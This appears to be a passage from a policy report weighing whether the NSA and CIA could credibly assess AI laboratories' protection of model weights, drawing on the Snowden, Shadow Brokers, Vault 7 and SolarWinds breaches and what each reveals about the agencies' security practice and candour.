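Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, has described the reforms more favourably. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) quotes her as saying, "We had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats." The agency began to treat every individual as a possible risk and to watch for unusual behaviour. It required two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks, and had independent auditors look for violations.

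Neuberger's account and the audits are compatible, since an agency may require two people to approve a sensitive decision while one person can still walk into a machine room alone. But Neuberger was describing rules she helped to introduce. The auditors checked whether staff followed those rules, so their evidence on that point is better.

### Whether an insider theft matters for an assessor

A defender of the NSA could say that Snowden's theft has little to do with the agency's ability to assess others. The agency gave him a clearance, an administrator's account and a job that explained his large file transfers, so he never had to defeat its hackers. The staff who break into foreign networks for the NSA were not responsible for securing the USB port on his computer, and they were no less skilled after he left for Hong Kong.

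This is correct about the red team's work, but an assessor also has to judge how well a laboratory controls its own staff. Tschirhart and Stockton note that copying the weights would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access to the files. A foreign service can try to recruit such a person while its hackers attack from outside. RAND's scale includes protection against insiders from SL-3 upwards.

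The NSA's experience is useful for assessing AI laboratories because few organisations know as much about how an administrator can misuse ordinary tools, or how quickly access privileges build up again after they have been cut. An NSA assessor could ask a laboratory how many people can read the model weights today and how many could a year ago, and insist on seeing the records.

Laboratories may also have an easier task than the NSA did. Analysts across an intelligence agency need to read many documents, and each stolen document has some value on its own. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most of a laboratory's work does not require direct access to a model's full weights. The weights can run to terabytes, and a thief needs nearly all of them. A laboratory can therefore restrict access to a small group and limit how much data anyone can move, with less disruption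 than such rules would cause at the NSA.

Secure the Net raises a harder problem for the agency. An assessor has to recognise when a fix exists only on paper, and the NSA failed to do this with its own fixes. Outside auditors found the problem by visiting the sites and trying the racks. Other parts of the NSA might examine a laboratory more sceptically than the agency's technology managers examined their own work, because they would have no stake in the result. This is a reason to have outsiders assess both the NSA and laboratories that assess themselves.

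### Skill, practice, custody and candour

The leaked documents described successful intrusions into the networks of some of the world's most capable technology companies, which suggests that the NSA is skilled at finding weaknesses.

The NSA has a long, poor record of putting security controls into practice. It promised specific controls in 2013, and its inspector general was still reporting problems with some of them about eight years later. The 2025 rating suggests that enforcement is still uneven, though the NSA did complete most of its 40 measures.

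The NSA failed badly to protect its files in 2013, when Snowden took its operational secrets and personal information about thousands of intelligence employees and contractors. If the NSA had held an assessor's notes on a laboratory's weaknesses, an administrator with similar access could have found them. The laboratory might then have struggled to learn whether its file had been taken. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents, but the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset and, according to the House committee, did not plan to assess most of the rest. The NSA failed to protect its secrets again in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the NSA's hacking tools.

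The NSA has become more candid since its claims to Congress in 2015. Its inspector general now publishes unflattering findings twice a year. In the 2025 report, the NSA Office of the Inspector General recorded no attempt by the agency to interfere with its work, and the agency accepted every recommendation. However, the office's list of unfinished recommendations goes back to March 2011.

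## The Shadow Brokers' release of NSA hacking tools, 2016–2017

From August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, who remain anonymous, published software that the NSA used in its operations, which the documents Snowden took had only described. Within a year, hackers working for North Korea and Russia had used some of it in attacks that cost hospitals and companies billions of dollars. An assessor's notes on an AI laboratory's weaknesses would help a thief in much the same way as the NSA's tools helped these hackers.

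### Eight months of releases

The Shadow Brokers' first post invited bids for "cyber weapons" that the group claimed to have taken from the Equation Group. Security researchers use that name for a team of hackers widely believed to be Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. The Shadow Brokers gave away some tools as proof and wanted at least a million bitcoin for the rest, according to tportal's *Izveli pljačku stoljeća, ismijali špijune i nestali*, a Croatian account of the case.

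The free tools attacked firewalls, which filter network traffic, from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese company Topsec. Fortune (2016) reported that the newest files seemed to date from 2013 and that some names matched those of NSA programmes in Snowden's documents.

Few people bid in the Shadow Brokers' auction. At the end of October the group published a list of computers that the NSA's hackers had supposedly targeted, and Fortune noted that the auction had raised just over two bitcoin.

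According to *The Story of Jian*, a study for the security company Check Point, on 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a listing of their files, which showed that they had tools for attacking Windows. Microsoft cancelled its regular February security update, and on 14 March it repaired the flaws behind several of those tools. On 14 April the group published the tools themselves (Itkin and Cohen, 2021).

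The April files included EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a Windows computer over a network without the user clicking on anything. They also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that an attacker could install afterwards, and DanderSpritz, a collection of programs for stealing passwords, avoiding antivirus software and moving on to other machines.

### Why the NSA kept the flaw secret

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no repair for it exists. EternalBlue exploited one in Windows. An agency that finds a zero-day can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw against foreign targets until someone else discovers it. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for five years, and a former official told the Washington Post that the intelligence it produced was "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know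 it was hacked?*

When an agency keeps a zero-day secret, everyone who runs the software remains exposed, including the agency's own government. Another former NSA employee told the Post that if a target had discovered EternalBlue and used it against the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

The US government uses a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) concluded that the NSA had used the process only once it could no longer stop the flaw from becoming public. The article is a commentator's interpretation of a newspaper report based largely on anonymous officials, so it may be wrong about when the NSA first considered disclosure.

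A laboratory assessed by the NSA could run into the same conflict. The agency's red team might find a zero-day in commercial software on the laboratory's servers that TAO is using against a foreign government. If the NSA told the laboratory, the supplier would probably learn of the flaw and fix it everywhere, so the agency would have a reason to leave its most serious finding out of the report. An assessor that does no spying, such as CISA, would have much less reason to do so.

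### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program made by North Korean hackers, began to spread through EternalBlue. It locked people's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to release them. It reached 200,000 computers in 150 countries in less than a day, according to Dagens PS's Swedish account, *Shadow Brokers*. British hospitals cancelled operations and diverted ambulances. A British researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain that happened to work as the program's off switch.

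NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian hackers put it into an update for an accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used. It then spread, partly through EternalBlue, to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost the data on 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

Estimates of WannaCry's cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars (Itkin and Cohen) to as much as $4 billion (Dagens PS). For NotPetya, tportal gave a figure of about $10 billion. In *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), Axios reported only that each attack caused billions of dollars in damage. These press figures have no published method, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

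The NSA was not solely responsible for these losses. Microsoft had released a patch almost two months before WannaCry that protected organisations from EternalBlue, but many had not installed it. The Hill reported that Mike McNerney, a former Defense Department cybersecurity official, complained that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was.

### How the tools got out

In September 2016, US investigators' leading theory was that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, according to four people with direct knowledge of the investigation who spoke to Reuters (Menn and Walcott, 2016, *Probe of leaked U.S. NSA hacking tools examines operative's 'mistake'*). The operative had admitted the mistake. Investigators were also asking whether the operative had left the tools there on purpose and whether a colleague had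 made matters worse, according to IAPP's summary of the report.

This theory covered the firewall tools, the only ones the group had published by then. The Windows tools could have left the agency by another route, but they also date from about 2013, so a single loss could explain both.

In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) tried to identify the group by considering who would publish such tools. He argued that criminals would have used them for profit, that Israel and France could have stolen them but would not have risked angering the United States, and that North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill. He thought Russia was more likely than China to be responsible. His argument is better evidence of who published the tools than of how they left the NSA, since a Russian service could have got them from a hacked computer or from an employee.

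Ten years after the Shadow Brokers' first post, nobody outside the investigation knows who they were, and prosecutors have charged no one over the leak. Former NSA staff have said that a current or former insider might be involved, according to the TechCrunch article *Ghost hackers* (2026).

### Two NSA workers who took secrets home

Investigators looking for an insider had at least two people to consider.

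Harold Martin worked as a contractor at several government agencies from 1993, employed by at least seven companies. Between the late 1990s and August 2016 he took classified papers and digital files and kept them in his house and car, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. CyberScoop put the total at up to 50 terabytes. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

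Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof that Martin had shared anything. The Shadow Brokers also kept publishing while he was in custody, which weakens the theory that he was behind them. Someone could still have copied files from him earlier, though no public evidence suggests it.

Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, wrote software for TAO, the unit whose tools the Shadow Brokers published. From 2010 to March 2015 he took home top-secret paper and digital documents. He was sentenced to 66 months in prison. The US attorney, Robert Hur, said that Pho's actions had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives "at great economic and operational cost", according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*.

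The Justice Department did not mention the Shadow Brokers in either announcement, so there is no official link between the leak and either man. Both cases still count against the NSA, because Pho kept taking material home for nearly two years after the agency began its reforms in response to Snowden, and Martin did so for three. An agency also has more trouble working out how a thief took material when there are several uncontrolled ways to remove it.

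### Chinese hackers had some of the tools first

Two security companies later found that Chinese groups had been using NSA tools, or copies of them, before the Shadow Brokers published any.

Symantec found that Buckeye, a group also known as APT3 or Gothic Panda, attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Buckeye installed a version of DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. This version worked on newer releases of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, so Symantec thought it probably came from a different source than the leak. Buckeye installed it with its own program, which exploited two Windows flaws, one that the NSA's tools also exploited and another that Symantec did not discover until 2018.

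Symantec's *Buckeye* is cautious about how the Buckeye hacking group obtained DoublePulsar, an NSA tool. It suggests that the group may have recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tool from the recording. Symantec found less support for two other explanations, a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue NSA employee. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for managing such tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. Symantec's press statement, *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak*, was more definite than the report's evidence, announcing the first case the company had seen of hackers recovering tools used against them and using them on others.

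Check Point's evidence is stronger. Itkin and Cohen examined a program they named Jian, which a Chinese group called APT31 had used to gain full control of Windows computers it had already entered. The defence company Lockheed Martin caught Jian in use and reported it to Microsoft, which repaired the flaw it exploited in March 2017. When Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs with the same unusual internal table, they found two NSA tools from the April 2017 release.

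One of these, EpMe, exploited the same flaw as Jian. Two teams can find a flaw independently, so the researchers compared details unrelated to the flaw. Both programs used the same arbitrary constants, including a pair of characters that make no sense in Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Both also named a window "h", as the NSA's tools had done since 2008.

The researchers found evidence in Jian that APT31 had copied the NSA's EpMe, rather than the reverse. Jian contained instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. Those instructions made sense in the NSA's collection, where EpMe shared code with another tool that did work on Windows 2000. A message inside Jian also misidentified the type of flaw, which suggests that APT31's programmers did not fully understand what they had copied.

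Itkin and Cohen were confident that the NSA's version came first, in 2013 at the latest, and that APT31 had obtained the actual files in about 2014. Part of Jian was dated October 2014, more than two years before the leak. They were less sure how APT31 had got the files. It might have captured them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or another network that APT31 was also watching, or it might have broken into computers that the NSA used for its operations.

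The loss of a hacking tool would clearly be a breach of the NSA only if someone broke into the agency or a rogue employee took the tool. Hacking tools have to run on other people's computers, where the owners may catch them. An assessor's report never has to leave a secure building, so tools caught this way are weaker evidence than the Shadow Brokers' collection of how well the NSA would protect such a report.

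The leaks raise a problem for testing. If a foreign service is already inside a laboratory's network, it could capture whatever tools the NSA's testers use there. The agency might therefore hold back its best tools, and a laboratory could pass without being tested against them.

### What a thief could do with an assessor's report

A full report would list a laboratory's flaws and explain how the testers combined them to reach the weights and which alarms failed to go off. An attacker might otherwise need months to learn this. A laboratory at SL-4 could probably stop a standard operation by a leading state's hackers, but it might not stop the same hackers if they had the report. More thorough testing by the NSA would make the report more useful to a thief.

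A defender of the agencies can reply that a stolen report is of little use once the flaws it describes are repaired. EternalBlue was nearly useless against a computer with the March 2017 update. A laboratory is better placed to make repairs than the world's Windows users were, because it runs its own systems and can fix them before the assessor finishes writing. It could also require the assessor to leave the detailed findings on its premises and take away only the verdict.

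This reply works for mistakes that the laboratory can correct itself, such as a badly configured server. It works less well for flaws in software the laboratory buys, because the laboratory must wait for the supplier to fix them, and suppliers can fall behind. In May 2026 Microsoft's managers told engineers that Anthropic's Mythos was finding flaws faster than the company could repair them, according to a ProPublica investigation reprinted on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page. In April alone the model had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. While waiting, a laboratory could sometimes shut down the affected software, but not if its staff depended on it.

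An assessor also learns information that a software update cannot make obsolete, such as who can read a laboratory's model weights. A foreign intelligence service that obtained that list could use it to choose whom to recruit. Old technical material can stay informative too. In 2026 researchers analysed a 2005 program whose name they had found in the Shadow Brokers' files, and concluded that its makers had designed it to interfere with software used by Iranian nuclear scientists.

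The reply is also limited because a laboratory cannot count on repairing its flaws before someone steals the assessment report, and it may not learn of the theft for years. The newest firewall tools were about three years old when the Shadow Brokers published them, so the thief may have had them for most of that time.

### The NSA's conduct before and after the leak

The tools are strong evidence of the NSA's skill. Itkin and Cohen found that the agency's collection included four separate ways of taking full control of a Windows computer, and Microsoft had not known about two of them when the NSA built it. But the tools are from 2013, and the NSA has since reorganised its hackers twice. *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency broke up the unit, known as TAO, after 2016 and restored it in July 2026 under the deputy director,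 Tim Kosiba, a former member. A former employee told Matishak that the break-up had separated the people who write the tools from the people who use them. The agency is probably still highly skilled, but the leak doesn't show how skilled it is now.

The cases of Martin and Pho are better evidence of the NSA's security practice than the leak is, because nobody has established which rule, if any, the source of the leak broke. Both men had agreed to clear rules on classified material and broke them for years. An assessor would criticise a laboratory that trained its staff well but never checked what they carried out of the building.

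The Shadow Brokers' release was a more serious security failure for the NSA than the Snowden leak, because it let other people use the agency's hacking tools, while Snowden's documents mostly revealed its capabilities to foreign governments. The tools were also among the secrets the NSA had most reason to protect, so a laboratory could not assume that the agency would guard an assessor's report more carefully.

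The NSA was more candid with some parties than with others. It warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. The warning gave Microsoft time to release a patch a month before the April publication, and it probably prevented a good deal of damage.

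Cisco and Fortinet got no such warning about the firewall tools. Reuters' sources said the NSA had known about the exposure for three years, according to *The leak of NSA hacking tools was caused by a staffer mistake* (Paganini, 2016). *FBI Probes Dumping Of NSA Hack Tools On Public Site* (Dark Reading, 2016) reported that the agency did not tell the manufacturers because its sensors had detected nobody else using the tools. These accounts rest on anonymous officials, but if they are right, the agency stayed silent because it lacked evidence that others were using the tools. Buckeye and APT31 were using other NSA tools in the same period, and private companies, not the NSA, revealed both cases.

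If the NSA lost a laboratory's file, the laboratory would be in the same position as the firewall makers. It would need a contract requiring the agency to report the loss immediately, even if no one seemed to be using the file.

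## The Vault 7 theft from the CIA, 2016–2017

On 7 March 2017, about seven months after the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had copied the files almost a year earlier, and the agency did not know about the theft until the announcement.

The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force investigated the theft and sent its final report to the agency's director in October 2017. Senator Ron Wyden made part of the report public by attaching a redacted excerpt to a letter to the director of national intelligence (Wyden, 2020). The findings are directly relevant to choosing an assessor because the CIA had reviewed and approved the network that Schulte stole from.

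### How Schulte took the files

From 2012 to 2016 Schulte worked in the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that breaks into foreign computers. He wrote hacking tools, and for a time he also administered one of the servers on which the unit built them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* gives the best outline of the theft, though it is the prosecutors' version.

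In March 2016 managers moved Schulte to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator privileges to give himself control of a project he had left. The CIA noticed, and managers warned him and ordered developers to hand their administrator privileges to another division.

However, Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it still worked after he lost his privileges. On 20 April, after the other developers had left, he used the session to restore his privileges, broke into the backups and copied the unit's archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

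The CIA managers noticed a warning sign and responded sensibly, unlike the NSA with Snowden. They failed because nobody checked that the order to revoke Schulte's privileges had taken full effect. An assessor could have found his open session by testing the server, but not by reading the paperwork, which showed that his privileges were gone.

Prosecutors said the theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. According to SecurityWeek's *CIA Unit That Crafts Hacking Tools Didn’t Protect Itself*, they told jurors that the files revealed efforts to hack Apple and Android phones and turn televisions into listening devices. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published mainly user guides and a limited amount of source code, so the leak was less useful to outsiders than the working programs the Shadow Brokers had released.

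The government needed three trials to convict Schulte on all the main charges. In March 2020 a jury found him guilty of contempt of court and lying to investigators, but could not agree on the theft charges. A second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking in July 2022. The trial judge later threw out an obstruction conviction and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). A third jury convicted him in September 2023 of offences involving images of child sexual abuse, which the FBI had found on his computer.

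Prosecutors asked for a life sentence, Fortune (2024) reported. On 1 February 2024 the judge gave Schulte 40 years, more than six of them for the images. *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, an article from the press-freedom group RCFP, describes this as the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying. Lee's *In Josh Schulte Case Press Won Some CIPA Unsealing* reports that Schulte was still appealing in July 2025, when the judge refused to suspend an order forfeiting his seized electronics during the appeal.

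### What was wrong with the network

The unit built its tools on a network called DevLAN, short for Development Network. The network held a source code repository called Stash, a platform called Confluence where developers shared documents, and a "Gold folder" with the final version of every tool.

The task force described day-to-day security there as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, so a record of an administrator's actions might not show who had taken them. The network had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives, a weakness Snowden had exploited at the NSA almost three years before. The unit had not separated most of its sensitive tools, so someone who needed one could reach many others. Old files stayed available to every user indefinitely.

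DevLAN also had no system for monitoring what users did and no robust way of auditing its servers. The task force thought these two controls could have deterred or detected the theft, and might have prevented it.

The theft was possible partly because of how the CIA divided responsibility for security. The agency centrally managed and monitored its main office network, which the task force called the enterprise system. The units that ran operations had their own "mission systems", including DevLAN, which the agency had for years left outside central control for the sake of speed. The owners of these systems could decide whether and how to police themselves. No single officer had the power to make sure that every system was secure.

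The CIA's insider-threat programme had the same gap. Its security reviews and training for privileged users concentrated on the enterprise system and left out the developers of hacking tools. Personnel, medical services, security, counterintelligence and other offices might each have seen part of a problem, but they did not always share what they knew. The task force concluded that the agency had failed to coordinate its response to warning signs about someone with access to its secrets.

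Former officials defended the unit in *Elite CIA unit that developed hacking tools* (Nakashima and Harris, 2020), a Washington Post story republished by IOL. One of them accepted most of the findings but denied that the unit had been careless. He said DevLAN was in a separate building with tightly restricted access, and the enterprise system met the "gold standard" for detecting insider threats. That praise is generous, since the CIA's main systems still lacked two-factor authentication in 2016.

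The same official also admitted that the CIA's hackers had believed they could audit DevLAN in much more detail than they really could. Contractors maintained the network, and the unit's leaders had misunderstood what the contractors were recording. These hackers were among the government's best at finding weaknesses in other people's networks, yet they were wrong about a basic feature of their own. An agency's skill at attack is therefore weak evidence that it will notice a missing defence when nobody has asked it to attack.

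### A network that had passed its review

The CIA had certified and accredited DevLAN. The task force also agreed with the unit that DevLAN complied with all agency requirements at the time of the theft.

An accredited network can be insecure because the reviewers missed something or because the standard required too little. DevLAN's lack of monitoring was a fault in the standard. The CIA had user monitoring safeguards on its enterprise system but did not require them on mission systems, so even a careful reviewer would have passed DevLAN. The shared passwords are harder to explain. Perhaps the CIA's rules allowed them, or perhaps the reviewers approved the network's design without watching how people used it, but the redactions leave this unclear.

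Some of OPM's systems had no valid authorization, while DevLAN's approval was in order, yet thieves stole data from both. A laboratory's certificate would be just as uninformative if it came from a review like the CIA's, and customers might trust the laboratory more because of it.

A defender of accreditation could say that the CIA had a bad standard and that a better one would have caught the problem. This is partly right, because the task force recommended extra protection for hacking tools, including strict limits on who could see them and physical and logical barriers between tools and teams. A reviewer who applied those rules to DevLAN would have had to fail it.

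But someone has to notice that a standard is too weak, and at the CIA the people best placed to notice had reasons not to. The owners of mission systems wanted speed. The task force blamed the slow spread of monitoring on choices about resources and on "cultural resistance". An AI laboratory that writes its own security rules and then certifies that it follows them has a similar problem, since its researchers also want to move files quickly. An outside assessor helps only if it can judge the rules as well as the laboratory's compliance with them.

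### Why the CIA could not measure the loss

The task force estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. It said it could not be more exact because DevLAN had not monitored its users, and it described its views on the size and timing of the theft as "educated assumptions".

It judged that WikiLeaks had everything in Confluence and Stash. It judged with only moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools from Stash when the folder held newer, more usable ones.

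The third reason assumes that WikiLeaks would have published the best material it had. But WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive, and a thief or publisher might hold back finished tools. The upper estimate of 34 terabytes is also easily large enough to include the folder. Prosecutors later said that Schulte had stolen copies of the unit's entire archive of tool development, without mentioning the Gold folder. The CIA's conclusion may well be right, but it rests mostly on what WikiLeaks chose to publish in the seven months after its announcement.

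A laboratory whose model weights were stolen would face the same question in a simpler form, because it would know the size of the files. If it had recorded how much data left its servers, it could often tell whether the thief had got the whole model. Without those records, its estimate would be as wide as the CIA's.

The missing records also helped Schulte's defence. His lawyer, Sabrina Shroff, argued at the first trial that hundreds of people could reach the network, so investigators could not be sure who had taken the files. The jurors failed to agree, though it is not known how much this argument influenced them, and a second jury later convicted Schulte.

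### Thefts that nobody publishes

The CIA learned of the theft because WikiLeaks announced it. If Schulte had given the files to a foreign government that kept them secret, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

Snowden, the Shadow Brokers and Schulte all wanted, or acted as if they wanted, the public to see what they had taken. A spy who stole the same material would want to keep the theft secret. The Chinese hackers who used NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers' release published nothing. Public lists of breaches therefore overrepresent leakers relative to spies, who are the attackers a laboratory most needs an assessor to understand.

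It also makes comparisons between agencies unreliable. Suppose one agency suffers ten thefts and notices one, while another suffers two and notices both. The first has worse security but looks better because it has fewer known breaches. Better monitoring can lengthen an agency's list of known breaches for a while even as its real losses fall.

None of this shows that foreign spies stole from the CIA's mission systems. The task force was describing what the agency would have been able to detect, and it gave no example of a second theft. A sceptic could fairly object that any organisation can be accused of having undetected breaches. It is therefore sensible to ask how each agency proposed as an assessor would know if it had been breached. If an agency can show that its monitoring caught a staged theft, that is some evidence that it would have detected real ones. The CIA could not have shown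 this for DevLAN in 2016.

The same test would suit a laboratory. A state that stole a model's weights would have good reason to run the model secretly on its own computers, so a laboratory's statement that it knows of no theft is only as reliable as its ability to detect one. A red team can measure that ability by copying a harmless file about the size of the weights out of the network and checking whether anyone notices.

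### The exemption from federal directives

Wyden argued that the CIA's failures were part of a wider problem, for which Congress was partly to blame. After a series of breaches at federal agencies, Congress passed the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding directives requiring agencies to protect their information against known or suspected threats. Congress exempted the intelligence agencies. Wyden said Congress had reasonably expected them to go beyond what the rest of the government did, but that the exemption had turned out to be "a mistake".

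His letter gave several examples:

- In January 2019, after hackers had hijacked internet domain names around the world, CISA ordered agencies to require a second proof of identity from anyone managing their .gov names. They had ten days. The intelligence agencies had still not done it when Wyden wrote, in June 2020.
- In October 2017 Homeland Security told agencies to adopt DMARC, a system that helps mail servers reject messages that falsely claim to come from an organisation. Nearly 80 percent had complied, according to a survey that Wyden cited. His staff checked with public tools and found that the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had not.
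- The intelligence agencies' shared network for top-secret information, known as JWICS, reportedly did not require a second proof of identity. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency had said in August 2019 that it was looking to upgrade the network.
- The inspector general for the intelligence agencies had made two new security recommendations, and 20 older ones remained open.

The lack of DMARC mostly endangers people who receive forged emails, and it is weak evidence of how well an agency protects its secrets. It does show that the agency neglected a cheap measure that most of the government had adopted. The gap on JWICS matters much more, because a thief could read top-secret files with one person's password. OPM lost its clearance records through the same weakness, although JWICS is harder to reach than OPM's network.

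Wyden's remedy might not have prevented the theft of the CIA's tools. The directives he cited covered email, websites and domain names, and would not have put monitoring on DevLAN. OPM was subject to outside rules and lost its files anyway. The exemption is also older than he implied, since an earlier version of the law, *44 USC 3543*, already left the CIA's systems to the CIA's own director. His case is stronger as an argument for outside oversight. An outside body that could give the CIA orders might have asked why DevLAN's rules were weaker than those for the office network.

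Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, for unclassified answers by 17 July 2020, as Nextgov's *CIA Report Prompts Call for DHS Cyber Authority Over Intelligence Agencies* (2020) reported. Ratcliffe's office does not appear to have published any. The CIA's press secretary, Timothy Barrett, declined to comment directly on the task force's report and said the agency "works to incorporate best-in-class technologies".

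As of December 2025, Congress had not removed the exemption, and the U.S. Code still excluded national security systems and certain other systems from Homeland Security's authority.

The agencies have reported progress in general terms. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026) describes more automated searching for intruders and a new "zero trust" strategy, which protects data wherever it is stored instead of relying on the security of the surrounding network. Both would address weaknesses like DevLAN's if the agencies apply them to mission systems. The announcement does not mention DMARC, a second proof of identity on JWICS, or the inspector general's 22 recommendations, so it does not show how many of the gaps Wyden identified had closed by 2026.

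ODNI has also created a shared store of security authorizations and told agencies to accept one another's approvals more readily. This saves much duplicated work, but if one agency approves a product or system as leniently as the CIA approved DevLAN, others may rely on the mistaken approval. The change matters to the laboratories because the director of national intelligence is one of the officials assigned to help secure them.

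### How candid the CIA was

The task force was unusually frank internally. It told the director that this was the largest data loss in the CIA's history and that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in the government. It gave a wide estimate of the loss, although a narrower one would have looked more competent. It also volunteered that data could be stolen from most mission systems without anyone noticing, which no outsider could have proved. It reported all this within eight months of the WikiLeaks announcement, and was much blunter than the NSA had been about its own unfinished reforms after Snowden.

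The report was frank only up to a point. It said that blaming the unit's current managers would be unfair because most of them had arrived after the theft. That may be right, but it meant that few people were named as responsible for the CIA's failures.

Outsiders got much less, because the CIA classified the report top secret and marked it for internal use. It became public only because the Justice Department prosecuted Schulte and the report became evidence in his trial. Wyden then obtained the excerpt from the Justice Department, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. He released it 32 months after the task force finished. If Schulte had pleaded guilty, the public might never have learned that the CIA had accredited DevLAN.

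Some of this secrecy was justified. The task force had described weaknesses that still existed in other CIA systems, and publishing them would have helped other thieves. The same reasoning would lead any assessor to keep a laboratory's weaknesses secret. But the CIA could have said early on, without identifying any system, that an approved network had failed and that it was changing its rules. Other organisations that relied on similar approvals would then have had a reason to check theirs.

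Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, complained in the Washington Post story that the breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, got far more public scrutiny than those at the NSA and CIA. Congress's intelligence committees can question the agencies in private, but a laboratory cannot. If a laboratory's security file went missing from an intelligence agency, the laboratory would need the right to see at least the parts of the agency's investigation that concerned the laboratory.

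The task force also found that the CIA had built its tools without preparing plans to limit the damage if someone exposed them. To avoid the same failure, an assessor and a laboratory should agree, before testing begins, which passwords to change, which staff to warn and which systems to shut down if the findings leak.

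## The SolarWinds compromise of federal networks, 2020

The CIA learned of Schulte's theft from WikiLeaks, and in December 2020 the US government also learned from an outsider, the private security company FireEye, about a Russian hacking campaign that had reached nine federal agencies. FireEye, which tested other organisations' defences, discovered the campaign because the hackers had broken into its own network and stolen its red-team tools. FireEye is the clearest case of a breached assessor that kept its standing.

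### A backdoor in a trusted update

The hackers used a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through a supplier's product that the target trusts. The product was Orion, network monitoring and management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds and used by many federal agencies.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the attack and the response in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). According to the report, the hackers first broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019. The hackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 they added a backdoor to a file that SolarWinds then unknowingly included in several updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

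After a customer installed the update, the malicious code did nothing for about two weeks, which helped it avoid detection. It then gathered information about the customer's systems and contacted servers that the hackers controlled. The hackers used this information to decide which customers to pursue, and could send them more malware through the backdoor.

Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, described the next stage to the Senate in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* (2021). He said the hackers took over parts of a victim's own network and then abused its login system to read email and other data in Microsoft's cloud. In many cases they seemed mainly to want sensitive but unclassified communications.

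The attack exploited the ordinary good practice of installing updates promptly. Customers who did this with Orion in the spring of 2020 installed a Russian backdoor, whereas organisations that promptly installed Microsoft's update in 2017 were safe from the stolen NSA tool EternalBlue. Any security approval that an agency had given Orion before February 2020 would have covered a clean version of the software, so the agency's paperwork could have been in order even if it later installed the backdoor.

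### Who received the update and who was spied on

According to Krebs (2020), SolarWinds told the US financial regulator that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 may have installed an update with the malicious code. Wales called those who installed the update "exposed" and used "compromised" only for the much smaller group whose networks the hackers entered through the backdoor.

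SolarWinds estimated that this smaller group included fewer than 100 of its customers. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). The two counts may differ because the hackers did not reach every victim through Orion. Wales said that some organisations had lost control of Microsoft accounts before the Orion backdoor existed, and that investigators did not know how the hackers had got in.

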